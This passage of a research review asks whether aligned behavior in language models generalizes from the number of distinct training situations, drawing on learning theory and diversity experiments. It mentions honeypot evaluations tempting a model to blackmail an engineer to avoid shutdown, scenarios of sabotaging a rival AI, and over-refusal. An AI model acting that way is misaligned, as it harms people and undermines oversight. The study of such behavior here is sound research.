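# Does Aligned Behavior Generalize from the Number of Distinct Situations Trained On?

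## What counts as a distinct situation and as a new one

Developers train large language models on examples of good behavior, such as being honest, refusing to help with serious harm, and accepting human oversight. Users will make requests that no developer foresaw, so the models also need to generalize, which means behaving well in cases outside their training data. One hypothesis is that good behavior generalizes when the training covers enough distinct situations. Testing this requires a way to count situations and a way to specify in what respect a later request is new.

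### How developers train for conduct

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. At this stage, it continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about executive orders, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, produced only the name and the dates of his two terms.

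Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the usual order, in which pretraining is followed by further training toward the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Alignment fine-tuning is the part of that further training that aims at good conduct rather than skill.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer shows the model a request with an example response and adjusts the model to make that response more probable, word by word. In one invented example, a user writes that their landlord won't sign a repair form and asks whether to sign it for him. The response advises against forging the signature and explains how to complain to the housing office.

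In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates several responses, each response gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model trained to predict their choices scores the responses. An item of this comparison data might contain the landlord question, one answer with tips for copying a signature, another that advises against it, and a label showing that a worker preferred the second.

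An AI can also do the judging. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the best-known scheme, Constitutional AI. A model drafts responses, criticizes them against written principles and revises them, and the revisions become SFT data. The model then writes pairs of responses, and an AI evaluator picks the better one in each pair. In the landlord example, the item would be the same two answers, a principle such as "prefer the response that does not help deceive a third party", and the evaluator's choice.

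Some alignment data contains no request. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe synthetic document fine-tuning, which continues training on machine-written texts that resemble pretraining data. A typical item would be a short story about an AI bookkeeper that finds a way to hide a loss but reports it instead.

### Counting situations

A situation is a kind of circumstance in which the model must make a decision, while an example is a single training item. The landlord question is an example, and its situation is roughly that a user is tempted to fake another person's consent.

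Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 demonstrations of declining a harmful request. The money could go to 100 situations (forging a signature, tracking a former partner's phone and so on) with 100 examples of each, or to 10,000 situations with one example of each. In general a budget of N examples splits into I situations with S examples per situation:

N = I × S

With N fixed, more situations means fewer examples of each. The notation comes from *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), which trained small models to apply text-rewriting rules. One rule replaces the first "iss" with "art", turning "mississippi" into "martissippi". Each rule counts as a situation and each input string as an example, so the number of situations, I, is known exactly.

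Alignment data has no such ready-made units. The easiest mistake is to count rewordings as new situations. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses four safety datasets of increasing diversity. The first pairs every prompt with one fixed refusal, the second picks at random from ten refusal sentences, the third uses a model's own safe answers, and the fourth rewrites those answers in ten styles, including witty and poetic ones. This is a sensible way to study the diversity of responses, but all four datasets use the same prompts, so the number of situations never changes.

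Shared structure is harder to spot. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the assistant assesses propeller damage on fishing boats, and staff suggest by email that it sabotage a competing AI before a test that will decide which system gets the work. In another, the assistant handles security for donor materials and could falsify the performance data in an unfair comparison with other systems. The trades and names differ, but the two are close to being one situation because in both an AI can cheat in a contest with a rival system.

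The way developers produce the data also doesn't settle where one situation ends and the next begins. For one set of synthetic documents, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred document types, split them into several thousand subtypes, and write several documents for each subtype. A reader could reasonably count about a hundred distinct situations in that set, several thousand, or as many as there are documents.

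### The effective number of situations

Even with agreed boundaries, a plain count misleads when one situation fills most of the data. Ecologists have the same problem with a forest of one common tree and many rare ones. Their remedy, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, brought into machine learning, is to take the exponential of the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total spreads over its parts. If p is the share of the data that a situation holds, then

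effective number of situations = exp(−Σ p log p)

where the sum runs over all situations and the logarithm is natural. When I situations are equally common, the result is I. When one situation holds everything, the result is 1.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, of which 900 come from one situation and the other 100 each come from a different one. A plain count gives 101 situations. The large situation has p = 0.9 and adds 0.095 to the entropy. Each small one has p = 0.001 and adds 0.0069, or 0.691 for all 100. The total entropy is 0.786, and exp(0.786) is about 2.2, so by this measure the dataset is only slightly more varied than one with two equally common situations.

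The effective number depends heavily on where one draws the boundaries between situations. If a second reader divides the 900 prompts into nine situations of 100 each, the effective number rises from 2.2 to about 16. If every prompt counts as its own situation, it is 1,000. The data is the same in each case, so an effective number means little unless its author also states what counted as the same situation.

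A low effective number also suggests that a model may generalize poorly, but it does not prove it. Zhang and colleagues trained models on a million examples and varied how much of the data a few rules took up. With 1,000 rules, a strong enough skew made accuracy on unseen rules fall sharply, because the rare rules hardly appeared and the model in effect trained on fewer than 500. With 10,000 rules or more, skew caused no such drop, although it lowers the effective number there too. Models can apparently still learn from rare situations if there are enough of them, and in the worked case the true value of the 100 single prompts may well lie between 2.2 and 101.

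The formula also leaves out how different the situations are from each other. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) splits diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fill them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). The effective number combines only variety and balance, so a hundred kinds of office fraud score the same as a hundred situations from offices, hospitals and battlefields.

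Friedman and Dieng's measure, the Vendi Score, fills this gap by using a similarity value for each pair of items, from 0 for wholly different to 1 for identical. Two items with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.75 items. The user still has to define similarity. A common shortcut is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places related texts near each other, and measure distances between the lists. Su and colleagues tested 21 measures of this type and found that disparity was the hardest component to detect. Their test on real text used Wikipedia topics as categories, but texts on different topics may require the same decision from the model.

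### Ways a request can be new

Researchers call test data out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs statistically from the training data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this label alone does not identify what changed. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) adds that researchers need to state both the type and the degree of the change, since no model can generalize to data that bears no resemblance to its training data. A claim that behavior generalized out of distribution is therefore incomplete without a description of how the test data differed from the training data.

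Five kinds of difference between situations matter most for alignment training. The table illustrates them by changing one thing at a time in a single training item, an English chat in which a user asks whether to forge a landlord's signature on a repair form.

| New in respect of | Test request |
| --- | --- |
| Topic | The user asks whether to fake a laboratory result |
| Wording | The user asks about signing "on his behalf" without telling him |
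| Language | The user asks the landlord question in Swahili |
| Chat or agentic setting | The user asks the landlord question while the model is sorting the user's files and email with tools |
| Who faces the dilemma | The model has to complete the form itself and can finish only by forging the signature |

In an agentic setting, the model acts through tools over several steps rather than only answering a person. Changing only the wording or language does not create a new situation, so a model can fail an out-of-distribution (OOD) test that contains no new situations.

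In practice, tests usually differ from the training data in several ways at once. Kutasov and colleagues built a training set of "difficult advice", chats in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight and asks the model what to do. They tested the trained models on honeypot evaluations, staged scenes that tempt the model itself to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. These evaluations differ from the training set in setting and in who faces the dilemma. They differ less in theme, because both involve a goal that someone could reach by improper means, and the team started the advice set from a summary of the behavior that worried them.

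In every row of the table, the request changes but the standard for a good answer stays the same. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) distinguishes this kind of change from one where the correct output for a given input changes. The second kind would occur if a developer rewrote its policy after training, and the model could not learn the new rule from the old data, however varied that data was.

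### Variation that should change the answer

Two requests can differ in a way that should not change the response, or in a way that should reverse it. Software testers check for both, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapts their methods to language models. It defines an invariance test as a change to the input that should not affect the output, such as a typo or a different place name in a review whose sentiment the model has to judge. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the output in a specified direction.

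For conduct, the user's spelling and a tool the model doesn't need are irrelevant variation, while whether the landlord agreed to the signature is relevant variation. Some features could be either. Kutasov and colleagues added varied system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, to chats with harmful requests. Some of these prompts tried to describe circumstances in which helping would be acceptable. Whether such a prompt should change the answer depends on what it claims and whether the model has reason to believe it.

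*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on answers that are all right in their own context can lead to misaligned answers in a kind of situation the training data lacks. For example, keeping data is good advice for researchers, because others may want to reproduce their work, but a phone app maker that keeps its users' sensitive data may violate their privacy. The team fine-tuned four small open models on about 1,000 question-and-answer pairs in which keeping or sharing data was proper, then asked about cases where privacy was at stake. Before the training, 0.2 to 2.4 percent of answers were misaligned, depending on the model. Afterwards, 11.9 to 31.2 percent were.

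The test questions resembled the training questions in vocabulary, which probably made the error easier to provoke, but thorough rewording only reduced the error. Mixing in general safety examples, up to four times as many as the original training items, did not reliably help, but adding examples of good answers from the privacy cases did. Bakman and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of the two kinds of question were very similar before any fine-tuning. An automatic count of situations that measures similarity using representations like these could therefore merge the cases that a developer most needs to keep apart.

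The same point applies to the 10,000 refusals. Even if we count them as 10,000 situations with one example each, they include no case in which the right answer is to help, so a model that refused every request would fit them perfectly. Data can have a high I without showing which requests the model should decline and which it should grant.

### Three views of what makes good behavior carry over

One view is that a model trained on enough distinct situations learns the rule they share and can apply it to new ones, so a fixed budget should go to more situations before more examples of each. Supporters of this view cite experiments in which learners begin to succeed on unseen tasks once the number of training tasks is large enough.

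Kutasov and colleagues favor another view, that explanation drives transfer. A demonstration alone shows which response is right but not why. Including the reason can teach a principle that also applies to situations the demonstrations don't cover.

The remaining view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model gets almost all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that alignment training mainly teaches it which format and style to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) aims to define this hypothesis more precisely.

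## The case for variety: learners trained on many small tasks

The view that varied training produces transfer has its best support outside alignment research, in sampling statistics, learning theory and experiments on small models whose training tasks researchers can count exactly.

### The arithmetic of a fixed budget

Suppose that every training example gives a noisy reading of one quantity, for instance how much weight a good response puts on the interests of people outside the conversation. The right weight differs from situation to situation with variance B. Examples of one situation scatter around that situation's own value with variance W. A developer who picks I situations at random, collects S examples of each and averages all the readings gets an estimate of the overall value. Its expected squared error is

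error = B/I + W/(I × S)

The first term reflects the risk that the chosen situations are atypical, and only more situations can shrink it. The second reflects the noise in individual examples and depends on the total number of examples, N = I × S, not on how the developer splits them.

With B = 1, W = 4 and N = 1,000, three ways of spending the budget compare as follows.

| Situations (I) | Examples of each (S) | B/I | W/(I × S) | Error |
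| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Spreading 1,000 examples over 1,000 situations instead of ten cuts the error about twentyfold. Adding examples of the same ten situations barely helps, because the error can't fall below 0.1 even with millions of them.

All of this depends on B. If B = 0, the error is 0.004 whether there are ten situations or a thousand. B is 0 for rewordings of one dilemma, and also for a hundred dilemmas that differ in topic but call for exactly the same weight. The number of situations therefore matters only if they differ in what the learner has to learn.

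An average is also much simpler than the rule alignment training has to produce, which must give different answers in different situations. Learning theory covers that harder case.

### What learning theory guarantees

In this literature, a task is a separate learning problem, such as telling the letter A from every other character. The learner uses what many tasks have in common to do better on the next one. Notation varies between papers, so in the formulas below, I is always the number of training tasks and S is the number of examples per task.

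*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; originally published in 2000) gave the first general analysis. Its learner first looks for a limited set of candidate rules that contains a good rule for every training task. When a new task arrives, the learner searches only that set, so it needs fewer examples to find a good rule. In handwriting recognition, a useful set would contain only rules that ignore small rotations of the image, since ignoring them helps with every character. Baxter mentions an earlier experiment in which a similarity measure learned from 400 Japanese characters helped a program learn 2,600 new ones.

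The guarantee assumes that training tasks and future tasks come at random from the same pool. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error that the chosen set allows on the whole pool exceeds the error on the training data by at most ε, provided that

I ≥ (256/ε²) × log(8·C₁/δ)

S ≥ (256/(I·ε²)) × log(8·C₂/δ)

and that I and S are both at least 64/ε². C₁ and C₂ measure how much freedom the learner has. C₁ is the number of representatives it takes to approximate, to within ε/32, every set of rules that the learner could choose. C₂ is the corresponding number for all the ways of taking one rule per task from a single set.

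The first condition does not include S, so under this guarantee no number of examples makes up for too few tasks. Adding tasks can reduce the number of examples needed per task, as long as log C₂ grows more slowly than I.

The formulas are a poor guide to how much data to collect. For ε = 0.1, they require more than 53,000 tasks with at least 6,400 examples each, over 340 million examples in all, even if C₁ has its smallest possible value of 1. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a real learner may need far less. The guarantee also covers only the average error over the pool. If that average is 0.05, up to a tenth of the tasks could still have an error of 0.5 or more, so the guarantee does not rule out rare but severe failures.

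Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, sharpened the analysis for learners that resemble neural networks. Their predictor has two parts: a representation h, which turns an input into a list of features and is the same for every task, and a small function f, which turns the features into an answer and is specific to one task. The learner fits both parts on the training tasks, keeps h, and fits a new f to S examples of a new task. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error exceeds the best achievable error by at most

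a·G/(I·√S) + b/√S + √(8·ln(4/δ)/I)

Here G measures how well the available representations can fit pure noise on the training inputs. The constant a depends on how sharply f may vary, and b depends on how rich the choice of f is and how large the features can get. For many common kinds of representation, G grows like √(I × S), so the first term becomes a constant divided by √I. The error from learning the representation then falls as the number of tasks grows, regardless of the number of examples per task.

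Maurer and colleagues explain this with an extreme case in which each task consists of one input with one answer. A hundred copies of that pair carry no more information than a single copy, so the learner in effect has I data points no matter how large S is. This is the case W = 0 in the variance formula, where the whole error is B/I.

They also work out an example where a learner sorts points in d dimensions into two classes and only K directions matter across all tasks. A safe number of tasks is then well above K² × d, while the number of examples per task only needs to be comfortably above K. With 100 dimensions and 5 relevant directions, that means well over 2,500 tasks but perhaps a few dozen examples of each. This is a clear theoretical argument for putting the budget into more tasks rather than more examples of each.

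Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, objected that this doesn't fit practice. Engineers usually transfer from a few tasks with a great deal of data each, and it often works. Under different assumptions they derived a bound in which every example counts. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the excess error on a new task is at most about

(1/ν) × √((C_h + I·C_f)/(I·S)) + √(C_f/m)

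C_h is the complexity of the shared representation, C_f is the complexity of the task-specific part, m is the number of examples of the new task, and ν measures how well the training tasks cover the features a new task might need.

The fraction under the first root equals C_h/N + C_f/S. For a fixed budget N, the first term doesn't depend on how the developer splits the data, and the second shrinks as the examples per task increase. If coverage stayed the same, this bound would favor fewer tasks with more examples of each, so adding tasks helps only when it raises ν.

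When each task is a vector in the space of features, ν is proportional to the amount of training in the least-covered direction (formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of the products wwᵀ over the task vectors w). Suppose there are 1,000 task vectors of length 1 in two dimensions. If half point along each axis, this amount is 0.5. If 999 point along the first axis and one along the second, it is 0.001, and the first term of the bound becomes 500 times larger. If all 1,000 point along the first axis, it is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Two tasks, one along each axis, would give 0.5, which is better coverage than the 1,000 tasks provide in either of the last two cases.

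The two bounds disagree because they make different assumptions. Maurer and colleagues allow tasks whose inputs have nothing in common, while Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that inputs follow the same distribution in every task. Alignment data fits the second assumption badly, because requests about medication don't look like requests about tax returns. Maurer and colleagues' result that extra examples of a task don't improve the shared part may therefore be closer to the truth for such data. But both bounds are upper limits on error, and neither establishes what a particular network will do.

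### From memorizing tasks to solving new ones

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied in-context learning in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

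A task in their experiment is a list of eight numbers, the vector w. The prompt contains up to 16 inputs, each also a list of eight random numbers, and the output for an input x is w·x plus random noise. To predict the next output, the model has to work out w from the earlier input-output pairs. Before training, the team drew M task vectors from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Every training prompt used one of these M vectors with fresh inputs and fresh noise. The team then tested the trained model on the same M vectors and on new vectors from the same distribution.

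The setting is useful because the best possible strategy is known exactly in both cases. For a model that will only ever meet the M training tasks, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of the stored vectors:

ŵ = Σ pᵢ·wᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²)

Eᵢ is the sum of squared errors that the stored vector wᵢ makes on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Stored vectors that fit the prompt well get nearly all the weight. For a model that may meet any vector from the Gaussian distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the answer slightly toward zero:

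ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²·Id)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs in the prompt, y lists their outputs, and Id is the identity matrix. The formula does not use any stored tasks.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the training tasks be w = 1 and w = −1, let σ² be 0.25, and let the prompt come from a new task with w = 3, with the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6). The stored vector 1 has a squared error of 20 and the stored vector −1 has one of 80, so the memorizing estimate is almost exactly 1. Ridge regression gives 15/5.25, or about 2.86. The memorizer can only return a weighted average of its stored vectors, even when none of them fits the prompt.

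The team gave each model the same total of 128 million training prompts and varied M. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizer, doing excellently on the tasks it had trained on and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its behavior moved toward ridge regression, and with enough of them it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does. Each task appeared in about two million prompts when there were 64 tasks and in only about 3,900 when there were 32,768, yet the model trained on 32,768 tasks generalized far better.

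The team then held M constant and doubled or quadrupled the number of prompts per task. With up to 16,384 tasks, the extra prompts made the model more specialized in its training tasks. With 32,768 or more, they made it more like ridge regression and better at new tasks. The diversity threshold lies between these two numbers, and whether more data per task hurts or helps transfer depends on which side of it the training set falls.

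At every finite M, the memorizing formula gives the lowest possible average error on the training tasks, so a transformer that generalizes does slightly worse on its training objective. Raventós and colleagues considered whether the transformer can't store so many vectors precisely and uses a blurred version of them. But on new tasks, it beat even a memorizer they built with the best possible amount of blur. They suspect that training inherently favors simpler solutions. In line with this, a stronger explicit penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, although it also made the predictions worse.

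### How firm the threshold is

Below the threshold, generalization can appear and then disappear as training continues. The team tracked how close a smaller transformer's predictions were to ridge regression during training. This model's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. With too few tasks, its predictions moved closer to ridge regression for a while and then drifted back toward the memorizer's. The time before this reversal grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so doubling the number of tasks delayed it by nearly 40 percent. A developer who tested such a model early would find good transfer that further training would then destroy. Above the threshold, the team saw no reversal, even when they trained for four times as long. This is good evidence that the reversal was not merely delayed, though no finite run can rule that out.

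The threshold also depends on the problem and the model. It was roughly 16,000 tasks for vectors of 8 numbers, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. That growth is modest compared with the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with dimension. A model that only memorized would need training tasks that cover much of that space. Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised its threshold, presumably because a larger network can memorize more. In the larger transformer, extra width made no difference.

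Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a threshold mathematically. They reduced the transformer to one simplified layer, for which they could calculate the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. With I tasks in d dimensions, and in the limit of long prompts and plentiful training data, this gap is

gap = (1 − I/d) × (1 + c·ρ/(1+ρ)) if I < d, and 0 if I > d

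where ρ is the variance of the noise and c is the number of training prompts divided by d times the prompt length. Without noise and with d = 100, the gap is 0.5 for 50 tasks, 0.1 for 90, and zero for any number above 100. Since the outputs themselves have a variance of 1 in this model, a gap of 0.5 is large. Away from the limit the gap doesn't reach zero but shrinks roughly in proportion to d/I. Parts of the derivation rest on heuristics, which the team checked against simulations.

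The coverage parameter helps explain the number d. Fewer than d vectors always miss some direction of a d-dimensional space, and a learner cannot learn how tasks vary along that direction.

Both teams find that the required number of tasks grows in proportion to the dimension, but Lu and colleagues find a threshold of one task per dimension, while Raventós and colleagues find about 2,000 in all three of their settings. The results differ partly because the teams define the threshold differently. One looked for the point where the gap closes, and the other for the point where extra data starts to help. Another likely reason is that a full transformer can store its training tasks and the simplified layer largely can't. A developer therefore can't use a threshold from one kind of learner to determine how many situations another kind needs.

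### Number and spread

In these experiments the training and test tasks come from the same distribution. A developer's training situations more often come from one narrow part of the space of possible situations, like the hundred kinds of office fraud in the discussion of diversity measures. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested this case. Each task is a vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, so it is a point on the surface of a sphere. The training tasks came only from a cap around one pole, and the test tasks came from the rest of the sphere, including the opposite pole. The half-angle of the cap determines how widely the training tasks are spread. At 90 degrees the cap covers half the sphere, and at 180 degrees it covers all of it.

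Every training prompt used a new task from the cap, so the models never had too few distinct tasks. With caps narrower than about 120 degrees, they did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, they did about equally well everywhere, even at the opposite pole, where they had no training. Noise in the outputs moved the transition to about 135 degrees. It stayed near 120 degrees when the team changed the number of dimensions or layers.

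This result supports variety, but the models had already trained on most of the space. A cap of 120 degrees covers 75 percent of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94 percent in ten. Filling in the missing region is very different from generalizing from a few kinds of dilemma to all the others. Training on smaller regions did produce some transfer, starting with caps of 45 degrees.

The coverage parameter of Tripuraneni and colleagues doesn't explain the 120-degree threshold. Reversing a vector doesn't change their measure, so half the sphere counts as covering the space as evenly as the whole sphere. But a 90-degree cap, which is half the sphere, wasn't enough for the transformer. The transformer may need wider coverage because its weights are frozen, while their learner can refit part of itself to each new task.

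Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of different sizes to see how the number and spread of tasks interact. Models trained on very few tasks failed on all new tasks. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks only inside that cap, while those trained on many tasks from a wide cap also handled new tasks outside it. Models trained on a small number of tasks from a wide cap did badly even on new tasks inside it, probably because the training tasks were too far apart. A developer who can afford only a few dozen situations might therefore do better to cover one area densely than to spread them across every area.

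Specialization also has an advantage. When the prompt contained only a few examples, models trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside their cap, because they could draw on training with similar tasks. The transition angle also varies with the setup. In a nonlinear version of the problem, it was about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the team drew the tasks.

### When more variety makes things worse

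A large, varied training set can still emphasize the wrong directions of variation. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) extended the solvable model of Lu and colleagues to tasks that vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others, with a different pattern in training than at test. The error in this model has two parts. The first depends on the test tasks only through their overall size, while the second grows when the test tasks vary mainly in directions that were weak in training.

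If training and test match well, the error falls steadily as the number of training tasks grows. If they match badly, the error can fall and then rise again, or rise throughout, because more tasks from the same source adapt the learner to that source at the expense of its actual use. In a small standard transformer, the team's measure of mismatch had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the error across test distributions. A much simpler comparison of the training and test patterns reached 0.96, so the broad finding doesn't depend on the details of the team's formula.

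It can also help to train on a different distribution of tasks from the one used in testing. When there were few training tasks, concentrating them more in the main directions than the test tasks lowered the error, since the learner could at least learn those directions well. The advantage faded as the number of tasks grew, and too much concentration hurt performance.

This weakens any simple rule about counting situations. By analogy, if a developer has mostly privacy dilemmas, adding a thousand more from the same source may not improve a model's handling of weapons questions, and could worsen it. The formula can predict this only if one knows how the future tasks vary, and a developer who knew how future requests vary would have a much easier problem.

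### New levels of the same game

In-context regression models get worked examples of each new task in the prompt, but a chatbot that meets a new dilemma usually gets none and has to apply what it already learned. A test from reinforcement learning is closer to the chatbot's situation in this respect. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, so the researchers could make as many levels as they wanted.

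They trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, and repeated the experiment five times. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps. They then measured how well the agents played new levels without further training.

Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels scored clearly worse on new levels than on their training levels, and the difference was still noticeable at 16,000. Agents with unlimited levels did best. They met about two million levels in training, roughly one per attempt. With a similar number of attempts, an agent limited to 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times. This matches the fixed-budget calculation, in which repetition adds almost nothing once the differences between situations dominate.

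The improvement was gradual, with no sign of a sudden switch from memorizing to generalizing. In a harder variant with several coins and moving monsters, agents again overfit with training sets of up to about 4,000 levels. In this variant, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels themselves. Cobbe and colleagues think that varied levels include easier ones, where agents learn skills they can use elsewhere.

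A better network architecture also raised scores on new levels, for every size of training set. With the number of levels fixed at 500, penalizing large weights, covering random parts of the image, and adding randomness to the agent's actions all improved transfer, and the added randomness helped most. A stronger network generalized better here, but a larger one needed more tasks in the regression experiment, so scale may not always change the required variety in the same direction.

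CoinRun levels also differ only in layout and difficulty. The goal never changes and the coin is always on the right, so success on new levels doesn't show whether an agent learned to seek the coin or to run to the right. A later experiment moved the coin to find out. A new level is like a familiar dilemma with changed details, such as a different landlord and a different form, so CoinRun results aren't evidence about dilemmas that call for a different kind of judgment.

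### What these learners lack

The transformers in the regression experiments started from random weights. Their only information about the family of tasks came from the training tasks, which helps explain why the number and spread of those tasks mattered so much. A language model at the start of alignment training has already been trained on text about forged signatures, tenancy law and people who regretted a lie, so it may need only a handful of situations to learn a rule it could already describe. In terms of the theory, pretraining may already have supplied most of the shared representation, leaving only the small task-specific part, which needs far less data to learn.

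The thresholds also concern an earlier stage of training, because Raventós and colleagues varied the tasks in pretraining. A language model's pretraining contains a vast range of problems, so the model may have passed many thresholds before a developer writes the first example of good conduct. A narrow alignment dataset could then work much better than the regression results suggest. It could also cause a kind of harm that has no counterpart in these experiments, because a model that knows many rules may find several that fit the examples and adopt one the developer didn't intend.

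A sentence can state a rule directly, along with its exceptions and purpose, while a regression prompt can convey a task only through pairs of numbers. The theory of learning from many tasks does not account for this additional source of information.

Finally, researchers running the small experiments know how many dimensions the tasks have, how far apart any two of them are, and which region is missing. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear, by contrast, how to divide text into tasks and measure their diversity, and this is harder still for moral situations. The results give good reason to expect that variety helps when situations truly differ. Finding out how much variety a pretrained model needs will take experiments on language models, such as those that vary the number of instructions in the training data.

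## The case for variety in language models, and how to split a fixed budget

The language experiment closest to the regression studies is the text-rewriting task that the notation I × S comes from. In both, researchers can count the tasks exactly.

### Applying rules the model never trained on

Zhang and colleagues described their string-rewriting experiment in three papers from 2024: *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* and *Only-IF*. The central experiment is the same in all three, so they count as one result.

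The team trained small six-layer transformers from random weights, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each input contained a rule and a string, and the model had to apply the rule to the leftmost match in the string.

Every training set had a million examples (I × S = 10⁶), and only the split between the number of rules and the examples per rule changed. The team tested each model on 100,000 examples with rules that were not in its training data. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules always failed on the new rules, although they had seen over 3,000 examples of each training rule. Models trained on 1,000 rules or more always succeeded, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change happens sharply at around 400 rules. As with the regression thresholds, more examples didn't help when there were too few tasks.

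In another version, some rules don't match anything in the string, so the correct output is the original string. Models trained on few rules left every string unchanged, including those they should have edited. Models trained on more than about 400 rules learned to tell when a rule applied, and it made little difference whether the unchanged cases were 10 or 50 percent of the data. A model trained on a few kinds of harmful request might similarly fall back on refusing everything, though this experiment can't show how many kinds would prevent that.

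A large number of rules wasn't enough if the rules were too similar. The team built three narrow families: strings that repeat each letter (aaabbbccc), strings that repeat a block (abcabc) and strings that mirror a block. Models trained on a single family with many repetitions scored zero on rules with fewer repetitions. Combining the first two families didn't help, but combining all three did. With 5,000 rules from all three, the models reached high accuracy even on rules from outside the families, though they still failed with 500.

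Three narrow families were enough to teach the general operation, which is encouraging. But two were not, and a developer could not have predicted that from the families.

The examples of each rule matter too. In the main experiment, training and test strings came from the same source. The team also varied how often the text to be replaced occurs in a string, which shouldn't affect the method, since the model only has to edit the leftmost occurrence. The test strings contained 1 to 20 occurrences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new rules, by the number of occurrences in the training strings. In the last column, that number varied from 1 to 20.

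| Training rules | Always 1 | Always 10 | Always 15 | Always 20 | Varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 71% | 59% | 28% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 71% | 88% | 84% | 73% | 94% |

Models trained on 500 rules failed almost completely without varied strings but reached 62 percent with them. A thousand rules were enough only when the strings also varied. These results qualify the advice to spend the whole budget on more situations, because several examples of one situation are redundant only if they resemble each other. Models trained on 200 rules, however, failed no matter how varied the strings were.

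All these models started from random weights. To test a pretrained model, the team needed a harder task, since most language models can already replace text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters according to a key in the instruction. The model again got only the unchanged cases right when trained on few distinct instructions, but it learned the whole operation when trained on more. The team found the same trend when they trained Mistral 7B, also a pretrained model, on 50,000 algebra problems and varied the number of algebraic rules.

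Pretraining therefore doesn't remove the need for variety when the model has to learn an unfamiliar operation. Pretraining may matter more for conduct, where the model has often already learned the rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting task is artificial and that they have no theory to explain the result.

### Mixing domains without adding data

*Only-IF* also includes tests on ordinary training data. In one, the team fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a coding model, on 20,000 examples. They replaced some of the coding examples with general instructions from the Alpaca dataset and measured the average score on four coding benchmarks.

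Trained on 20,000 coding examples alone, the model scored 64.2. Replacing 2,000 of them with general examples raised the score to 67.1, but replacing 5,000 gave only 64.5. A model trained on 75,000 coding examples scored 66.4, slightly less than the best mixture, though that margin is too small to rely on. The gain at equal size is more convincing, because the same substitution improved a second coding model by about as much, from 65.4 to 68.1.

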